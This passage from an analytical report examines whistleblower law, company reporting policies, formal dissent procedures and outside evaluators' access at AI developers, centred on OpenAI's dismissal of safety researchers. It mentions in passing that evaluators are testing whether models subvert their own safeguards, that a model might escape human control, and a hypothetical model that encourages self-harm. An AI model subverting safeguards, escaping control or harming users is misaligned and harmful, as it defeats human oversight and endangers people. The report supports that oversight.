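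Clear rules have a drawback for management, because a company cannot list every kind of sensitive information in advance and a narrow list would help someone determined to find a loophole. OpenAI could still give its staff examples, name a person who can approve disclosures quickly, and promise that nobody will lose their job for following that person's advice. Korbak and colleagues asked for something similar when they urged the company to "set out clearly" how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

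### Signs of a chilling effect

The letter's claim that former colleagues had become afraid is plausible, but it comes from people with a grievance who no longer worked at the company. Wang told staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Her warning may itself have frightened some employees who believed it, even though she was urging them to take a stand.

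Independent evidence is limited and mixed. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, described a debate "inside the walls of OpenAI" in the week after the dismissals. Not everyone there had fallen silent, then, although the people arguing may have been those with the least to lose. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no reports of an outside review testing either side's account.

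In November, sources told Axios about dangerous unreleased models, which suggests that the dismissals had not stopped everyone from talking. But frightened employees might talk to a reporter anonymously instead of speaking under their own names or using the company's own channels, so leaks could increase even if the dismissals had a chilling effect. Axios also did not say how many of its sources worked at OpenAI.

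Some people were cautious about speaking openly before October. Many had signed the July petition anonymously, and in Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Yet the three researchers, two of whom joined OpenAI after he left, say they could disagree openly until their dismissal. The earlier chill had either eased or affected publications more than internal discussion.

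OpenAI could measure much of this itself by comparing September with November: how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators, and how many concerns they raised under their own names and anonymously. If named reports fell while anonymous ones rose, that would suggest fear. A fall in both would be harder to interpret, because staff might have given up on reporting or had fewer problems to report.

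## Safeguards for dissent and risk reporting

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Several other safeguards can help when a company's reassurances or employees' fear might suppress a warning. Laws against retaliation make it less risky to speak up. Reporting channels bring a concern to somebody who can act on it, and formal dissent procedures require that person to answer. Outside evaluators can find faults that nobody inside has reported, and standards for honest communication help protect staff from being misled.

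### Whistleblower law

The California law, SB 53, overlaps with a European directive, a voluntary European code of practice and a proposed federal law.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety incidents; all employees for breaches of the law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Contractors, smaller harms, public disclosure |
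| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, suppliers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no law |
| EU code of practice | Workers at companies that signed it | Systemic risks from the company's models | Public authorities | Voluntary |
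| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a serious danger | Congress, federal officials or a manager | Still in committee in June 2026 |

SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Only they are protected when they report a danger that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the size of this group is unclear. The group might include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and a court may have to decide.

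The law protects employees most once a dispute reaches court. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can temporarily block the punishment, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so.

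Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. But an employee who uses this channel in good faith can still lack protection, because a retaliation claim requires "reasonable cause to believe", a stricter standard. The law also does not forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report.

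California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Only developers with annual revenue over $500 million count as large, so an employee's lawsuit is a greater threat to them than the fine. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California State Assembly, although developers often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

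The European directive covers contractors and requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The directive also allows workers to go public if nobody acts on their report in time or the danger is imminent, while SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even in those cases.

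The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals more directly with safety culture. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's indicators of such a culture include leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Another indicator is that companies do not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, as long as the workers reasonably believe the information is true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

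Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors, and MeriTalk reported plans for a companion bill in the House. Under the bill, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. Twenty-two groups wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill had not left its first Senate committee by June 2026.

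### An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco finds, a week before launch, that a new model would give a novice instructions for making a nerve agent. The company has followed its published safety framework and filed every report the law requires, so nobody has broken a rule.

Under SB 53, the engineer's protection depends first on their job. Someone who tests models for chemical risks is almost certainly a covered employee, but someone who maintains the billing software and saw the result by chance probably isn't. The danger qualifies if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is this serious, but doesn't have to be right.

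The engineer could then safely report the test result to a manager or the attorney general, but would have no clear protection for sending it to a journalist or an outside evaluator. LawAI also warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. In the earlier model of reporting, halving the chance of retaliation cuts the reporting threshold from 10% to 5%. If the engineer also thinks a report is only half as likely to help, the threshold returns to 10%.

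Suppose a model encourages suicidal users to harm themselves and might contribute to hundreds of deaths over a year. This falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the deaths would happen one at a time and the law lists only certain kinds of danger, such as help with weapons or a model that escapes human control. New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

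The engineer's lawyer would probably look for a rule the company had broken. If the company had published a materially misleading statement about its catastrophic risks, any employee could report it to the authorities. This might make the nerve agent case viable, but not the suicide case.

An engineer in Munich would have a better argument in the nerve agent case. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so launching a model with an obvious unaddressed danger may break the law. The European directive would then protect the engineer's report, regardless of job title. The federal bill would help in the United States because it covers a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety and sets no minimum number of deaths.

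### Company reporting policies

Company rules can cover concerns that the law leaves out, but employees cannot always enforce them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest policy that any leading developer has published. Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders. Google DeepMind had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026.

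| | OpenAI | Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | A reporting line that allows replies to anonymous staff | Anonymous reports of suspected breaches | An anonymous helpline under Google's general code of conduct |
| Recipient | The compliance team, which may involve senior leaders or a board committee | The executive responsible for the policy, or board members if the report concerns that executive | No published route for AI risks |
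| Deadline for a reply | For misconduct, 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update; none for AI safety concerns | None stated | None published |
| Publication of results | No commitment | Updates to the board, no commitment to publish | No commitment |

OpenAI's policy would cover both of the San Francisco engineer's concerns, because staff may report any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or society. But the company treats these reports less formally than reports of misconduct. It says the process is "not considered a formal investigation" and aims to check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. This is reasonable for a scientific disagreement that no investigator could settle, but an engineer who reports an urgent danger has no date by which to expect an answer.

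The policy also contains some internal persuasion. OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is true, but NASA's managers before the *Columbia* accident might have met the same criteria. OpenAI adds that staff should still raise concerns about safety.

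The policy barely addresses the situation of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. It protects reports to regulators, police and Congress, but does not mention outside evaluators such as METR, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A researcher who follows the advice to speak up may still not know how much they can tell an evaluator.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI praised the new deadlines, but these appear only in the part of the policy about misconduct. It also found no way for employees to appeal an outcome, no clear independence from executives, and no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide some of these in practice.

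Other ratings rank the companies differently because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic 2.44 and Google DeepMind 1.54, while an international standard for whistleblowing systems scored 8.35. The analysis predates both companies' current policies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, but those grades also reflect company structure. The index's reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

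AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. It cites research finding that more than nine in ten retaliation cases brought against companies under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most people report internally first, so that figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the American securities regulator had initially raised the matter inside their company. The legal advice is still sensible, because federal securities law protects people who report to the regulator better than those who report only to their employer.

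### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator and NASA

An employee can use a reporting channel and hear nothing useful back. Two American agencies have procedures that require managers to answer a technical objection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power, calls its version the differing professional opinion programme:

1. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established agency position first tries to resolve it informally with managers.
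2. If that fails, the person submits a written objection, and the programme's staff check that it qualifies.
3. The head of the office or region appoints a panel of three to review the objection independently, including one person chosen by the objector.
4. The panel reports to the office head, who makes a decision and explains it in writing.
5. The objector can appeal to the agency's top manager, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them.

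The agency can publish the file afterwards. A separate procedure lets employees attach an objection to a draft document before managers approve it, when the decision is easier to change.

Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the programme in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, about 14 months after he filed. He got an independent review and written reasons, and the public could eventually read both sides. But the plant kept running throughout, and the agency whose position he was challenging made the final decision.

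Employees may still be afraid to use the procedure because they have to give their names. In the NRC's *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns and Differing Views* (2018), some employees who had used the agency's dissent procedures believed managers had punished them for it.

NASA set up its procedure after the *Columbia* accident. People who disagree with a decision can accept it, support it despite their disagreement, or formally dissent:

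1. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations.
2. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. Management's decision goes into the project's permanent record.
4. The dissenter can appeal upwards, as far as NASA's administrator.

In an emergency, the two sides can present the disagreement orally. NASA also gave senior engineers and safety officials funding that does not depend on the projects they review, so a project manager cannot cut their budgets for objecting.

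The joint statement addresses a failure in the *Columbia* case, where the management team heard only a brief summary of the engineers' analysis. If both sides had approved a written summary, managers would have found it harder to overlook what the engineers did not know.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might come off its fuel tank again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. *Discovery* landed safely, though one safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right. The case shows that senior officials could object on the record, but we can infer little from it about whether a junior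 engineer would have dared to.

An AI developer could adopt the joint statement, the independent panel and the right of appeal without giving up its final say. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. A milder rule would let leaders override the group only if they gave written reasons that the board and the objectors could read.

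### Access for outside evaluators

All these procedures depend on somebody inside the company recognising a danger. Outside evaluators have not spent months hearing the company's message, so they may notice dangers that employees have learned to ignore.

Access determines what outside evaluators can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described much closer access after the Hugging Face break-in. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over six days, and METR said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

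On 9 September US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to say by 24 September whether it had restricted what the investigators could see (Blumenthal, 2026). Three days after his request, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. The three researchers OpenAI later dismissed worried that the company would use their departure to retreat from the promise.

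OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

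The pilot is a clear improvement on brief visits, but it does not give evaluators the access an employee would have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a frightened employee cannot report concerns to them in confidence.

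OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It also has confidential information to protect, which it will remove before evaluators publish. Apollo, however, won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine.

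Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners and hoped it would lead to fuller access, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September commitment. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the October dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch leads AIWI, which nine months earlier had called OpenAI's reporting policy the most comprehensive in the industry. A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, and SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation if they report what they find.

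### Standards for honest internal communication

Management could also make its own messages easier to check. Four practices would address most of the failures in the disputes over Maven, military AI and OpenAI's dismissals.

The first safeguard is to disclose a contested contract before employees start work on it, including the customer, the permitted uses and who can enforce the limits. Employees could later compare this disclosure with the contract or with news reports. In 2026, OpenAI published contract language and then changed its terms, while Google did neither, which is weak evidence for this practice.

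Managers should also state the strongest objection in words that its supporters would accept, which they can check by asking them. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) reviewed experiments and found that messages that raised and answered objections were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages. Merely mentioning the objections did not help. Answering objections is therefore both honest and effective, but a skilful answer can also reassure people about a real danger, so it would be safer to let critics reply at the same meeting.

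When a claim turns out to be false, the correction should go to everyone who heard the claim, as prominently as the original. An engineer could check its reach by comparing the two recipient lists. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, found that corrections reduce the influence of false information but do not remove it. A company should therefore check a safety claim before presenting it at an all-hands meeting, because a correction cannot fully undo its effect. OpenAI's first assurance about surveillance under its Pentagon contract was a claim of this kind.

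The fourth practice is to survey staff anonymously before and after a campaign and share the full results with them. To help managers tell whether staff are persuaded or afraid, the survey should ask how likely they think serious harm is, whether they would report a fault, and what they expect would happen if they did. The EU code treats anonymous surveys as a sign of healthy culture, which shows that regulators find them practical. It does not show that surveys make a company safer, which depends on whether managers act on the answers.

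### Leaks, delay and misuse

These safeguards have drawbacks, and companies mention the risk of leaks most often. Everyone who learns the terms of a contract or the weaknesses of a monitoring system can pass them on. A rival could copy a technique, and an attacker could exploit a weakness. This risk is a good reason to let evaluators inspect sensitive systems on the company's premises. It does not justify requiring them to tell the company whenever an unapproved employee contacts them, since evaluators can keep a source's name confidential without removing sensitive information from the premises.

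Delay may be harder to manage. A review that took 14 months, as Peck's did, would outlast the commercial life of many AI models. Developers would need a faster review, perhaps by a panel that reports within ten days and can recommend postponing a launch. Even a ten-day delay may hurt a developer if a competitor is close to launching. Launching while the panel works avoids that delay, but if the objection proves right, the developer may have to withdraw a model that customers already depend on, and it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

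Employees can also misuse the channels. Someone who expects to lose their job for poor work could file a safety report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. SB 53 leaves the company free to discipline people for unrelated conduct, but the heavy burden of proof it places on the company could make managers reluctant to dismiss anyone who has recently reported. Anonymous channels let people falsely accuse colleagues with little risk to themselves, and may produce reports too vague to investigate. OpenAI does not protect knowingly false reports, which is fair as long as it still protects honest mistakes. An engineer who reports a suspected fault with incomplete evidence will often be wrong, and a company that punishes such mistakes will also receive fewer reports of real faults.
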